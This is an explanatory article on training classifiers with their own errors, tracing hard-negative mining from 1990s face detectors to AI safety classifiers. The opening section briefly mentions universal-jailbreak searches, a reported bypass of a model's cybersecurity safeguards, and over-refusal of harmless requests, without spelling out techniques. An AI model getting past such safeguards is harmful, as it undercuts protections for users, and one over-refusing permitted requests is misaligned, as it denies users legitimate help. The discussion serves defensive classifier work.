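# From hard-negative mining to automated red teaming: training safety classifiers on their own mistakes

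## Safety classifiers, their errors, and the idea of training on mistakes

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful enough to block. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers alongside them. The classifiers block some harmless messages and let some harmful ones through. One of the oldest ways to improve any classifier is to find its mistakes, label them correctly and retrain it with those examples added. Builders of image detectors used this method from 1994. Developers of safety classifiers now use a similar method, partly with attacks that other language models write.

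### Where a safety classifier sits

Many safety classifiers are themselves general language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples. A classifier of this kind is called a guard model if the developer releases it for others to use. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that reads only the request. It classifies the request before the chat model receives it, and the application determines whether to allow the message, block it, log it or pass it to a person.

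Other classifiers read the answer, often while the chat model is still producing it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has moved to a classifier that reads the request and answer together, because an answer in coded vocabulary can look innocent by itself but much less so beside the request that set up the code, as its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this classifier first scores the request alone, then scores the growing answer a few word fragments at a time. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* notes that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

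A chat model also refuses some requests on its own because its developers train it to. Those refusals are learned by the same network that handles every other task. A safety classifier is a separate model, so developers can retrain it or make it stricter without changing the chat model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals and safety classifiers as distinct layers, along with offline detection, which looks for misuse after the fact. For the disallowed-content tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its models without the surrounding safeguards, so the scores reflect only the models' own trained behavior. It also trained the biology refusals separately from the classifiers, to make it less likely that both would fail on the same input. The separation is imperfect because some newer classifiers read the chat model's internal activations (the numbers it computes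 while producing an answer) and so depend on the particular model they monitor.

A refusal classifier, unlike a safety classifier, judges whether an answer declines the request. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate task, useful among other things for measuring over-refusal, the declining or blocking of harmless requests. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to kill a frozen computer program, and the chatbot declines. A good safety classifier would find nothing harmful in the request or the answer, while a good refusal classifier would report a refusal. Identifying this as over-refusal requires both results.

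### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most safety classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. "Positive" in this vocabulary means harmful, which takes some getting used to. A false positive is a harmless message that the classifier flags; a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Three ratios summarise how often each happens:

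- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful.

Recall is computed only from harmful messages, and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision depends on both classes, so it falls as harmful messages become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

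A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless users. Zaratiana and colleagues use 0.5 for their harm categories, though no rule makes that value the right one. Cunningham and colleagues started from a refusal rate they considered tolerable, and set the threshold for their combined classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

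How low a threshold can reasonably go depends on what happens to a flagged message. If flagged messages are refused, each false positive denies a user an answer. On Fable 5, the biology classifier instead sends flagged requests to a less capable model, so a false positive affects the user less. False positives matter even less in the first stage of a two-stage system, where a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a better one. These false positives only use some extra compute, so Cunningham and colleagues could let their first stage pass on about 10% of traffic.

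Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, a developer has to change the model so that harmful messages more reliably score above harmless ones.

### Why rare harm means many false alarms

If the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, is 0.1%, then 1,000,000 messages include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 900 of the harmful messages and miss 100. It would also flag 1% of the harmless messages, or 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags would be correct, so its precision would be about 8%, with roughly eleven false alarms for every harmful message caught.

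Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. The classifier is right on 99.0% of messages, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%.

The general formula appears in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

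For half of all flags to be right, true positives and false positives must be equal in number. At a base rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, one-eleventh of the rate in the example. The table keeps recall at 90% and varies the base rate and false-positive rate.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Harmful messages flagged, per million | Harmless messages flagged, per million | Precision |
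|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) do the same calculation for a hypothetical defence against deepfake fraud. They point out that the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well scores separate the two classes, stays the same at every base rate. It can therefore conceal how much precision depends on the base rate. In the first row, where half the test set is harmful, the unchanged classifier from the worked example has a precision of almost 99%.

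A base rate of 0.1% may be too high for any single category of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At 0.017%, the example classifier's precision would be 1.5%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, though these come from people in distress and are not harmful requests in the sense used here. For harm in answers, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. The combined rate for all kinds of harmful requests will be higher than any one of these figures.

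The true base rate is hard to determine, partly because people tend to estimate it with classifiers. In the worked example, using the share of flagged messages as the base rate would give 1.09%, eleven times the true rate.

It can make sense to keep a classifier's threshold low even when its precision is low. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Anthropic went much further in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked on the grounds that misuse there could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). That choice also blocks queries from harmless users, and a better classifier would block fewer of them.

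### The mining loop

In its general form the method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on a starting set of labelled examples.
2. Run it over a large pool of examples outside that set.
3. Collect the ones it gets wrong, or nearly wrong.
4. Have a judge (a person or another model) confirm the correct label of each.
5. Add them to the training set, retrain, and return to step 2.

If $D_t$ is the training set in round $t$, $f_t$ the classifier trained on it and $U$ the pool, the next training set is

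$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{(x, y) : x \in U,\ f_t(x) \neq y\}$$

where $y$ is the correct label of $x$. The current classifier appears inside the selection rule. What enters the training set therefore depends on the weaknesses of one particular model at one particular moment.

When harm is rare, labelling more messages at random wastes nearly all of the annotators' work. To find 100 hateful threats at the rate that Markov and colleagues observed, annotators would have to read nearly 600,000 prompts. The harmless prompts would teach the classifier little, because it already handles most of them correctly. In training with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, the size of the gradient with respect to the model's raw output equals the gap between the score and the correct label. A harmless message that scores 0.9 therefore produces a gradient 900 times as large as one that scores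 0.001.

A classifier whose precision seems too low for blocking messages can still be very useful for finding harmful ones. In the worked example, about 8% of flagged messages are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all messages, so an annotator who reads only flagged messages finds harm about 80 times as often.

Markov and colleagues built their moderation system around such a loop. They scored a large random batch of real traffic with their latest model and sent three selections to annotators: messages with high scores; messages with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain; and a random sample, so that part of the data still reflected actual use. For rare categories, this procedure found up to 22 times more undesired examples.

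The labelling step needs care because when a classifier and a label disagree, the label is sometimes wrong. A collection of apparent errors therefore includes mislabelled examples. To find these, Markov and colleagues split their training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They then audited a random portion of the disagreements between model and label. If more than 30% of the audited examples were mislabelled, they had all the disagreements relabelled.

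### Hard negatives and hard positives

The loop can search for either kind of error. A hard negative is an example of the negative class that the current model scores as positive or nearly so, such as a harmless request that looks harmful to a safety classifier or a patch of background that looks like a face to a face detector. Hard-negative mining collects such examples and retrains the model on them. Early image detectors were improved this way, and the method was then called bootstrapping. Labelling the examples took almost no work, because any detection in a photograph without faces was a mistake. The term is now used more loosely. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies it to harmless prompts generated to share vocabulary with harmful ones, whether or not any model had misclassified them.

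A hard positive is an example of the positive class that the current model misses, such as a harmful request in disguise. Hard positives are much more difficult to find in ordinary traffic than hard negatives. In the worked example, checking the 10,890 flagged messages yields 9,990 false positives to train on. The 100 harmful messages the classifier missed are among 989,110 unflagged ones, about one in 9,900, and the classifier's scores may not help locate them. Writing new hard positives is usually more practical. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail, and developers train on the attempts that succeed. Automated red teaming uses an attack generator, a model or search program that produces inputs meant to make another model fail. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's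 safeguards across many different requests.

Reducing one kind of error can easily increase the other. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. This was a false negative, although Anthropic regarded the behaviour it exposed as routine defensive work. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but reported that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The biology classifier was flagging too many benign requests, so Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what it should catch, described the benign uses in detail, built new training data from the rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%, and the company checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful content.

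Mining in either direction produces a training set that is not a random sample of real use, which raises two concerns for both image detectors and language models. One is distribution skew. Because the mined examples differ from the inputs a classifier receives in use, it may improve on those examples without improving on real inputs. The other is overfitting to the source of the examples, whether an earlier model or an attack generator. The classifier may learn patterns specific to that source instead of learning to recognize harm.

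## 1994 to 2010: image detectors trained on their own false alarms

### Too many non-faces to store

Face detectors of the 1990s moved a small square window across a photograph, repeated the scan at several scales, and classified the contents of each window as a face or a non-face. Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio built such a detector at MIT, with a window of 19 by 19 pixels. *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (1994) describes how they collected examples of the two classes to train it.

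Faces were scarce but easy to collect. Sung and Poggio gathered 1,067 from mugshot databases and other sources, then enlarged the set to 4,150 by adding mirror images and slightly rotated copies. Non-faces were plentiful, because any window of any size in any photograph is a valid non-face unless it tightly frames a frontal face. A research group at Carnegie Mellon University later counted 146,212,178 windows in 120 photographs of scenery, or about 1.2 million per photograph. Nobody could store or train on all of them with the computers of the time. A random sample would fit on a disk, but most of its windows would hardly resemble a face, and it might contain few that do.

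### The loop of 1994

Sung and Poggio's "boot-strap" strategy was an early version of the mining loop. They started with a small and possibly incomplete set of non-faces, trained the classifier, ran it on random images, and added the non-face windows it misclassified as faces to the set. Then they retrained the classifier and repeated the search.

The final training set held 47,316 patterns: 4,150 faces and 43,166 non-faces. Sung and Poggio justified the loop by arguing that examples the classifier gets wrong should steer it away from its current mistakes. They noted that the same procedure could add faces the detector had missed, but they used it only for non-faces.

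Sung and Poggio also used mined patterns to help define the classifier's inputs. For each window, the system computed distances to twelve reference clusters, six fitted to faces and six to non-faces that look like faces, and a small neural network classified the window from those distances. To find the face-like non-faces, they built a reduced detector with only the face clusters, ran it over a large set of random images and kept all 6,189 false positives. They reasoned that some of these patterns lie closer to the centre of a face cluster than some real faces do, so a system that measures only closeness to faces will confuse the two.

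They tested this by replacing the six non-face clusters with six more face clusters. On 23 cluttered images containing 149 faces, the share of faces found fell from 79.9% to 69.6%, and false positives rose from 5 to 74. A change of threshold alone would not have made both kinds of error worse. However, the test covers mined patterns only as a source of features, so it does not show whether they make better training examples than random ones.

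### Sung's control experiment

Sung made that comparison in his doctoral thesis, *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection* (1996). He trained one detector in two rounds of the loop, on the 4,150 faces and just over 40,000 non-faces, about 6,000 of them from the second round. He trained a control on the same faces and 40,000 non-faces picked at random. He tested both detectors on 23 cluttered images with 147 frontal faces. The last two columns below are calculated from his counts.

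| Non-faces used in training | Faces missed | False alarms | Total errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 23 | 13 | 36 | 84.4% | 90.5% |
| Random | 15 | 44 | 59 | 89.8% | 75.0% |

Mining removed most of the control's false alarms, including one near the left knee of the footballer Mia Hamm. But the mined detector also missed eight more faces. Sung explains that he had used the loop to select better non-faces while leaving the set of faces unchanged, so the detector became better at rejecting non-faces and slightly worse at finding faces. Adding thousands of non-faces that resemble faces tends to push the boundary between the classes toward the faces, and without new faces to counter this, some unusual faces can end up on the wrong side.

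Sung compared the detectors at only one threshold each. A stricter threshold on the control would also have reduced its false alarms and made it miss more faces, so isolating the effect of mining would require comparing the detectors at many thresholds. The counts are also small. If the errors were independent, the difference between 15 and 23 missed faces would have a standard error of about 6, so the rise in misses could be chance. The fall from 44 false alarms to 13 is about four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

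The comparison probably also understated the benefit of mining, because Sung gave the control the same non-face clusters as the mined detector, and those clusters came from mined patterns. He argued that a detector trained with no help from mining would have made even more errors.

### Mining as cheap active learning

Sung also offered a theory of why the loop works. He related it to active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled. Ideally, the program would choose the example that most reduces its expected error across all possible inputs. That calculation is intractable for many kinds of model, so Sung simplified it twice.

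The first simplification considers only how uncertain the current model is at a single input. Let $D_n$ be the $n$ examples seen so far, $\hat g_n$ the current estimate of the function to be learned, and $g$ any function that might be the true one. The uncertainty at input $x$ is

$$L(x) = \int P(g \mid D_n)\,\big(\hat g_n(x) - g(x)\big)^2\,dg$$

$L(x)$ is the average squared gap between the current estimate and the possible true functions, weighted by how probable each function is given the data. The program requests the label of the input where $L(x)$ is largest. Sung cites the physicist David MacKay's result that this simpler rule agrees with the ideal rule for models that are linear in their parameters and have a quadratic penalty, but warns that it may choose worse examples for other models.

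The second simplification leads to the loop. Active learning usually assumes that labels are hard to get, but in a photograph without faces every window is already known to be a non-face. A program can therefore check whether the classifier is wrong about a window instead of computing the integral. The loop assumes that uncertainty is high for the windows the classifier gets wrong and low for the rest, which it skips. It also adds many examples between training rounds, while strict active learning would add only the best one.

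Sung stressed that this substitution depends on error and uncertainty being highly correlated. Either can occur without the other. If the classifier flags windows that score above 0.5, a non-face that scores 0.49 counts as correct, so the loop skips it even though the classifier is almost as uncertain as it can be. A classifier can also be confident and wrong. Such an error may reveal a real gap in the training data, or the label may be wrong. Markov and colleagues address the first case with borderline sampling and the second with label audits.

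Sung's evidence for the ideal rule was stronger than his evidence for the loop. In one simulation, he generated 5,000 random target functions, and the ideal rule learned them with a lower average error than random sampling did from the same number of examples, especially when examples were few. His evidence for the loop was the face experiment and an analogy with epsilon-focusing, a method that learns in stages and draws each new batch of examples from a smaller region of the input space. Epsilon-focusing has a bound on the number of examples it needs, but the loop had none. A proof that the loop converges came only later, for one family of classifiers.

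### Starting from random pixels

Rowley, Baluja and Kanade at Carnegie Mellon adapted the loop for a different detector in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (1996). Their neural network took the pixels of a 20 by 20 window as input, after some correction for lighting, and produced a score between -1 and 1. The first negatives were 1,000 images of random pixel values, rather than real images of things other than faces.

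After training the network on faces and static, they ran it on a photograph of scenery with no faces in it, so every score above zero was an error. They added up to 250 of these errors, chosen at random, to the training set and resumed training from the network's current weights. They then repeated the process, using 120 photographs in all. The limit probably mattered most at the start, because a network that has seen only faces and static is likely to flag many ordinary patches. Without a limit, these early errors could have filled most of the training set.

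A typical run selected about 8,000 of the 146 million available windows, or one in 18,000. Apart from the static, every negative in the training set was there because an earlier version of the network had misclassified it as a face. The training set also had about 16,000 face examples, made by slightly altering each of nearly 1,050 faces 15 times, so faces outnumbered mined non-faces by two to one. In the test photographs, there were 507 faces in 83,099,211 windows, or one in about 164,000. The detector worked despite this extreme distribution skew. One network found 92.7% of the faces and raised one false alarm for every 47,002 windows it examined. Because faces were so rare, even this low rate produced 1,768 false alarms, nearly four for every face found.

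Rowley and colleagues reduced the false alarms by counting a detection only when two networks agreed. Networks that start from different random weights make different early mistakes, so they collect different negatives during mining and develop different biases. Requiring agreement therefore removes many errors that only one network makes. Two networks that separately raised 1,768 and 1,546 false alarms agreed on only 209, although the share of faces found also fell, to 87.0%.

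The two networks' errors were still far from independent. Independent errors would have produced, on average, about 0.03 shared false alarms in the whole test, but there were 209. Some patches evidently looked enough like faces that both networks misclassified them, even though each network was trained on its own set of mined negatives.

Rowley and colleagues also report that the results of mining can vary by chance. They trained two of their network designs a second time, presenting the negative images in a different order. The order affects which mistakes a network makes, and so which examples it trains on next. For one design, false alarms rose from 1,768 to 2,176 and recall fell from 92.7% to 91.3%. For the other, false alarms rose from 1,546 to 2,508 and recall rose from 91.9% to 92.7%. Part of the second change may be a shift in threshold, since recall rose along with false alarms,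 but the first design got worse on both measures.

An earlier account of the system, *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* by Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, compares it with Sung and Poggio's on the same 23 images. Two of Rowley's networks together found 87.1% of the faces with 15 false alarms, while a version of Sung and Poggio's system found 81.9% with 13. Rowley's networks were trained on far fewer non-faces, about 8,000 compared with 43,166. But Rowley and colleagues also used nearly four times as many face examples, a different kind of network and a vote between two networks, so the comparison cannot show whose mining was better.

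### A cascade of stages

In these systems, each round of mining replaced the classifier with a new version. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) instead kept the classifier from every round. Its detector is a cascade of 38 classifiers, called stages. Each stage either rejects a window or passes it to the next, and the detector reports a face only if all 38 accept the window.

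The features are simple differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles, such as the eyes and the cheeks below them. Within each stage, a learning method called AdaBoost selects the features one at a time, and after each selection it gives more weight to the examples that the latest feature classified wrongly. The stages themselves come from a mining loop:

1. Train a stage on the faces and the current non-faces. Add features and lower the threshold until the stage lets through few enough non-faces and keeps enough of the faces.
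2. Discard all the non-faces used so far.
3. Run the whole cascade built up to this point on photographs without faces, and collect its false positives.
4. Use these as the non-faces for the next stage, and repeat until the cascade as a whole reaches its target false-positive rate.

Step 2 differs from Sung and Poggio's method, in which the set of non-faces only grew. A single classifier trained only on its latest mistakes might begin to repeat its old ones. In a cascade, the earlier stages continue to reject the easier non-faces, so later stages don't need those examples.

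If stage $i$ passes a fraction $f_i$ of the non-faces that reach it and a fraction $d_i$ of the faces, the false-positive rate and detection rate of a cascade with $K$ stages are

$$F = \prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i \qquad\qquad D = \prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i$$

Viola and Jones give the example of ten stages that each pass 30% of non-faces and 99% of faces. Together these stages would pass about six non-faces in a million and 90% of faces. Ten mediocre filters thus combine into a very strict one, but no later stage can recover a face that an earlier one rejected, so each stage has to keep almost every face. With 38 stages that each keep 99% of faces, the detector would find only 68% of them. The first stage of the actual detector uses two features, keeps close to 100% of faces and rejects about half of non-faces.

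For the first stage, Viola and Jones drew non-faces at random. For each later stage, they collected up to 6,000 false positives from a pool of 9,500 photographs, which held about 350 million windows. The last stages could therefore train on a few thousand very difficult examples filtered from hundreds of millions, too many for any single classifier of the time to train on directly. But hard negatives become scarce as the detector improves. Once a cascade passes only one non-face in a million, roughly the rate Viola and Jones thought practical use required, a pool of 350 million windows yields about 350 new examples. The task is also harder for later stages, because the windows that reach them already resemble faces. For the same detection rate, a late stage therefore has a higher false-positive rate than an early one.

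Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast because its first stage discarded most windows. As in Sung's experiment, the control benefited from the method under test, because the single classifier trained on all the examples that the ten stages had used, including the false positives mined along the way. Viola and Jones remark that choosing non-faces for it might have been difficult without the cascade. The experiment shows that using stages saves time, but it cannot measure what mining contributed to accuracy, because both detectors trained on the mined examples.

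### One round for pedestrians

Pedestrians are harder to detect than frontal faces because their posture and clothing vary so much. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced a way to describe an image window by the directions of the edges in each small part of it. They classified these descriptions with a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.

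They first trained a preliminary detector on pedestrians and 12,180 patches picked at random from 1,218 photographs without people. They then searched those same photographs exhaustively for false positives, added these to the random patches, and trained the final detector on the combined set. If there were too many false positives to fit in memory, they kept a random subset. For their standard detector, retraining improved performance by 5% at a rate of one false positive per 10,000 windows. They stopped after one round of mining because further rounds made little difference.

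The gain is clearer than in Sung's experiment because Dalal and Triggs measured it at a fixed false-positive rate, so a change of threshold alone can't explain it. But their experiment isolates the effect of the choice of examples slightly less well, because they retrained the detector on more negatives as well as harder ones, whereas Sung kept the two training sets about the same size.

Searching for false positives only in photographs without people also missed some errors, as Wojek, Walk and Schiele describe in *Multi-Cue Onboard Pedestrian Detection*. To detect pedestrians from a moving car, they added street scenes with people to the images they searched. Many of the highest-scoring false positives were parts of bodies. A window around someone's legs is a mistake for a detector that should frame the whole person, but a search limited to photographs without people never finds this error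 because there are no legs in them. Street scenes were harder to label, because an annotator had to mark the pedestrians and Wojek and colleagues then had to decide how closely a detection must match a marked person to count as correct.

They also merged overlapping false alarms before adding them to the training set. A detector usually fires several times around the same spot, so without merging, a single confusing lamp post could enter the set many times. Merging gave each confusing spot the same weight and left room in memory for a greater variety of errors. Wojek and colleagues write that such details are often crucial for performance but seldom discussed in the literature.

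### How many rounds make a fair comparison

By the late 2000s, researchers had many combinations of features and classifiers and needed to know which worked best. One obstacle was that Dalal and Triggs measured false positives per window, while the number per photograph also depends on how densely a detector scans. At one false positive per 10,000 windows, a detector would produce about four per photograph if it scanned as many windows in each as Viola and Jones did, and about 120 if it scanned as many as Rowley and colleagues did.

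Per-window scores could also put the wrong system ahead. Wojek and colleagues point out that the motion features that Dalal and others proposed improved the per-window score but did not beat Dalal's own still-image features in a complete detector. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) dates the change from per-window to per-image evaluation to around 2009.

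The mining procedure also made detectors harder to compare. In *New Features and Insights for Pedestrian Detection*, Walk, Majer and colleagues (2010) report that the number of bootstrapping rounds, which they call a commonly underestimated detail of training, drastically affects both the absolute and the relative performance of different combinations of features and classifiers. Dalal and Triggs had already measured a gain from one round, so the effect on absolute performance is unsurprising. The effect on relative performance is more troublesome because the number of rounds can determine which system appears to be better.

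Suppose, with invented numbers, that detector A misses 30% of pedestrians after one round and 28% after three, while detector B misses 35% after one round and 22% after three. A researcher who stops after one round will recommend A, and one who continues to three will recommend B. Each researcher used the same photographs and the same number of rounds for both detectors, but the detectors trained on different data because each one's training data included its own false positives from those photographs.

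Giving both detectors one fixed set of mined negatives would not solve the problem. Negatives mined with A are the ones A got wrong, and they may include few of the patches that B misclassifies. B would then train without the examples that would help it most. Using the same set as a test would instead make A look worse than it is.

A comparison is fairer if each system mines its own false alarms until further rounds stop improving its results on separate validation images, and if the researchers publish the results after every round. If computing time is limited, a fixed number of rounds is also reasonable, but the comparison then measures how much each system gains from that much mining, not how good it can become. Dalal and Triggs had good reason to stop after one round with their own detector, but a rival tested under the same rule might lose only because it needed a second round. A small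 difference between two systems also means little unless the researchers have trained each one several times, because the order of the photographs alone could raise false alarms by more than half in the networks that Rowley and colleagues retrained.

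## After 2008: when mining hard examples works and when it misleads

The mining loops of the 1990s came without proof that they would reach the best classifier. Pedro Felzenszwalb and two colleagues presented a new object detector in 2008. A fuller account, *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010), gave such a proof for support vector machines, the kind of classifier Dalal and Triggs had used to find pedestrians.

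### A guarantee for support vector machines

One photograph can yield 100,000 windows. Felzenszwalb and colleagues wanted to train on a small part of the background windows and get exactly the classifier that the full set would have produced.

A support vector machine gives each example $x$ a score $f_\beta(x)$, where $\beta$ is the list of weights it learns. With labels $y = 1$ for objects and $y = -1$ for background, training on a set $D$ means finding the weights that minimise

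$$L_D(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i \in D} \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i f_\beta(x_i)\big)$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ sets how much errors count relative to that term. The second term adds up the hinge loss, which is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1, a distance called the margin. A background window that scores -3 has no loss, while one that scores -0.4 is on the correct side but inside the margin, so its loss is 0.6.

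Felzenszwalb and colleagues call an example hard if $y f_\beta(x) < 1$ and easy if $y f_\beta(x) > 1$. The window at -0.4 therefore counts as hard, although Sung and Poggio's loop would have skipped it as correctly classified. The algorithm keeps a changing subset of the examples, called the cache:

1. Train the support vector machine to its optimum on the cache.
2. Search the full set for hard examples. If the cache already holds all of them, stop.
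3. Remove easy examples from the cache, as many as convenient.
4. Add new examples, including at least one hard example that the cache lacked, and return to step 1.

When the algorithm stops, every example outside the cache $C_t$ has zero loss, so the objective has the same value on the cache as on the full set. For any other weights $\beta'$, the examples outside the cache can only add to the loss. Hence

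$$L_D(\beta) = L_{C_t}(\beta) \le L_{C_t}(\beta') \le L_D(\beta')$$

and no other weights do better on the full set.

The algorithm also has to stop eventually. Removing easy examples in step 3 doesn't change the optimum, because those examples have zero loss at the current weights and at all weights close to them. Adding a hard example in step 4 raises the objective's minimum. Because the minimum rises in every round, the same cache can never occur twice, and a finite set of examples has only finitely many possible caches. An individual example may still leave the cache and return later.

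The final cache may look very different from the full set, but this doesn't harm this classifier because the missing examples have a hinge loss of exactly zero and would have contributed nothing. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so even an example that gets a score of 0.99 for its correct class has a loss of about 0.01. Leaving out 100,000 such examples removes a total loss of about 1,000, which changes the optimum.

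The guarantee has three other conditions. The pool must be finite and fixed. This is true of a collection of photographs but not of the requests people send to a chatbot, especially if some people rewrite their requests to get past the classifier. The labels must be correct, because the algorithm finds the optimum for whatever labels it receives. The problem must also be convex, so that any minimum training finds is the lowest one.

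Felzenszwalb and colleagues' detector meets the last condition only in part. It matches a template for the whole object and further templates for its parts, but the training photographs are labeled only with a box around each object. The program therefore has to estimate where the parts are, which makes the training problem non-convex. It fixes the estimates for the positive examples, uses mining to solve the convex problem that remains, then revises the estimates and repeats the process. The proof covers only the mining step, and for practical reasons Felzenszwalb and colleagues ran that step for a fixed number of rounds instead of until it converged.

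### How much background is enough

Searching for hard negatives took most of the time spent training such a detector, at 5 to 10 seconds per photograph and sometimes several passes over thousands of photographs. In *Training deformable part models with decorrelated features* (2013), Girshick and Malik measured how much of that search was necessary. They trained a pedestrian detector like Dalal and Triggs's on random subsets of the 1,218 photographs without people and scored it by average precision, which is precision averaged over levels of recall.

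| Photographs searched | Average precision | Standard deviation over 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.6% | 20.4 |
| 8 | 67.4% | 7.1 |
| 64 | 76.2% | 0.7 |
| 1,218 | 80% | (full set) |

About a twentieth of the photographs was enough to get most of the performance. Results were similar for the part-based detector on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. Its mean average precision was 32.3% with 200 photographs and 34.5% with about 2,300.

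This finding is about photographs, though, and each one contains many windows. At 100,000 windows each, 64 photographs would still offer more than six million candidates. The large spread with two photographs also shows that results can depend heavily on which backgrounds a small pool happens to contain.

For pedestrians, a method that used only the average background and its variation, with no hard negatives, reached 75%. On the harder benchmark, Girshick and Malik's version of that method reached 18.0%. Several differences in training contributed to the gap. When they changed only the templates, from ones based on background statistics to support vector machines trained against background windows, the score rose from 24.4% to 30.7%. Coarse background statistics seem to be nearly enough for an easy task but not for a difficult one.

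Girshick and Malik recommend comparing designs on a small set of photographs and using the full set, if at all, only for the final model. This saves a lot of time, but Walk and colleagues found that the amount of mining can change which detector looks best, which is a reason to repeat close comparisons on the full set.

### Mining inside each training step

Deep neural networks learn in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples, and a detector may need hundreds of thousands of steps. The older mining loops froze the classifier while they searched tens or hundreds of photographs, which would slow this kind of training dramatically. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) explains that the leading detectors of the mid-2010s had given up mining for this reason, and presents a method that freezes the network for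 only one step at a time.

They applied it to Fast R-CNN, a detector that classifies about 2,000 candidate regions in each photograph. At every step the program takes two photographs and computes the current loss of all their regions, about 4,000 in total. It picks the region with the highest loss, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this until it has 64 regions from each photograph. Only these 128 regions then update the network. If $S_t$ is the set of selected regions and $\ell_i$ the loss on region $i$, the update in its simplest form is

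$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The method selects hard positives as well as hard negatives, because it looks only at the loss.

Mean average precision rose from 67.2% to 69.9% on PASCAL VOC 2007, and from 19.7% to 22.6% on COCO, a larger and more difficult benchmark. Each training step took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57.

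Part of the gain came from training on more regions rather than from choosing the hardest ones. Shrivastava and colleagues also trained the network on 2,048 regions per step without selecting by difficulty. With an adjusted step size, it reached 68.7%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. With a smaller network, training on more regions gave only a third of the improvement (59.6% for the ordinary method, 60.4% with more regions, 62.0% with mining).

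Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the examples and changed how much each one counts. Their detector has no first stage to remove obvious background, so it classifies about 100,000 locations per photograph. Let $p_t$ be the score that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy loss is $-\log(p_t)$, and focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right answer:

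$$\text{FL}(p_t) = -(1 - p_t)^{\gamma}\log(p_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, the value that worked best, it divides the cross-entropy loss by 100 for an example at $p_t = 0.9$ and by at most 4 for a misclassified example.

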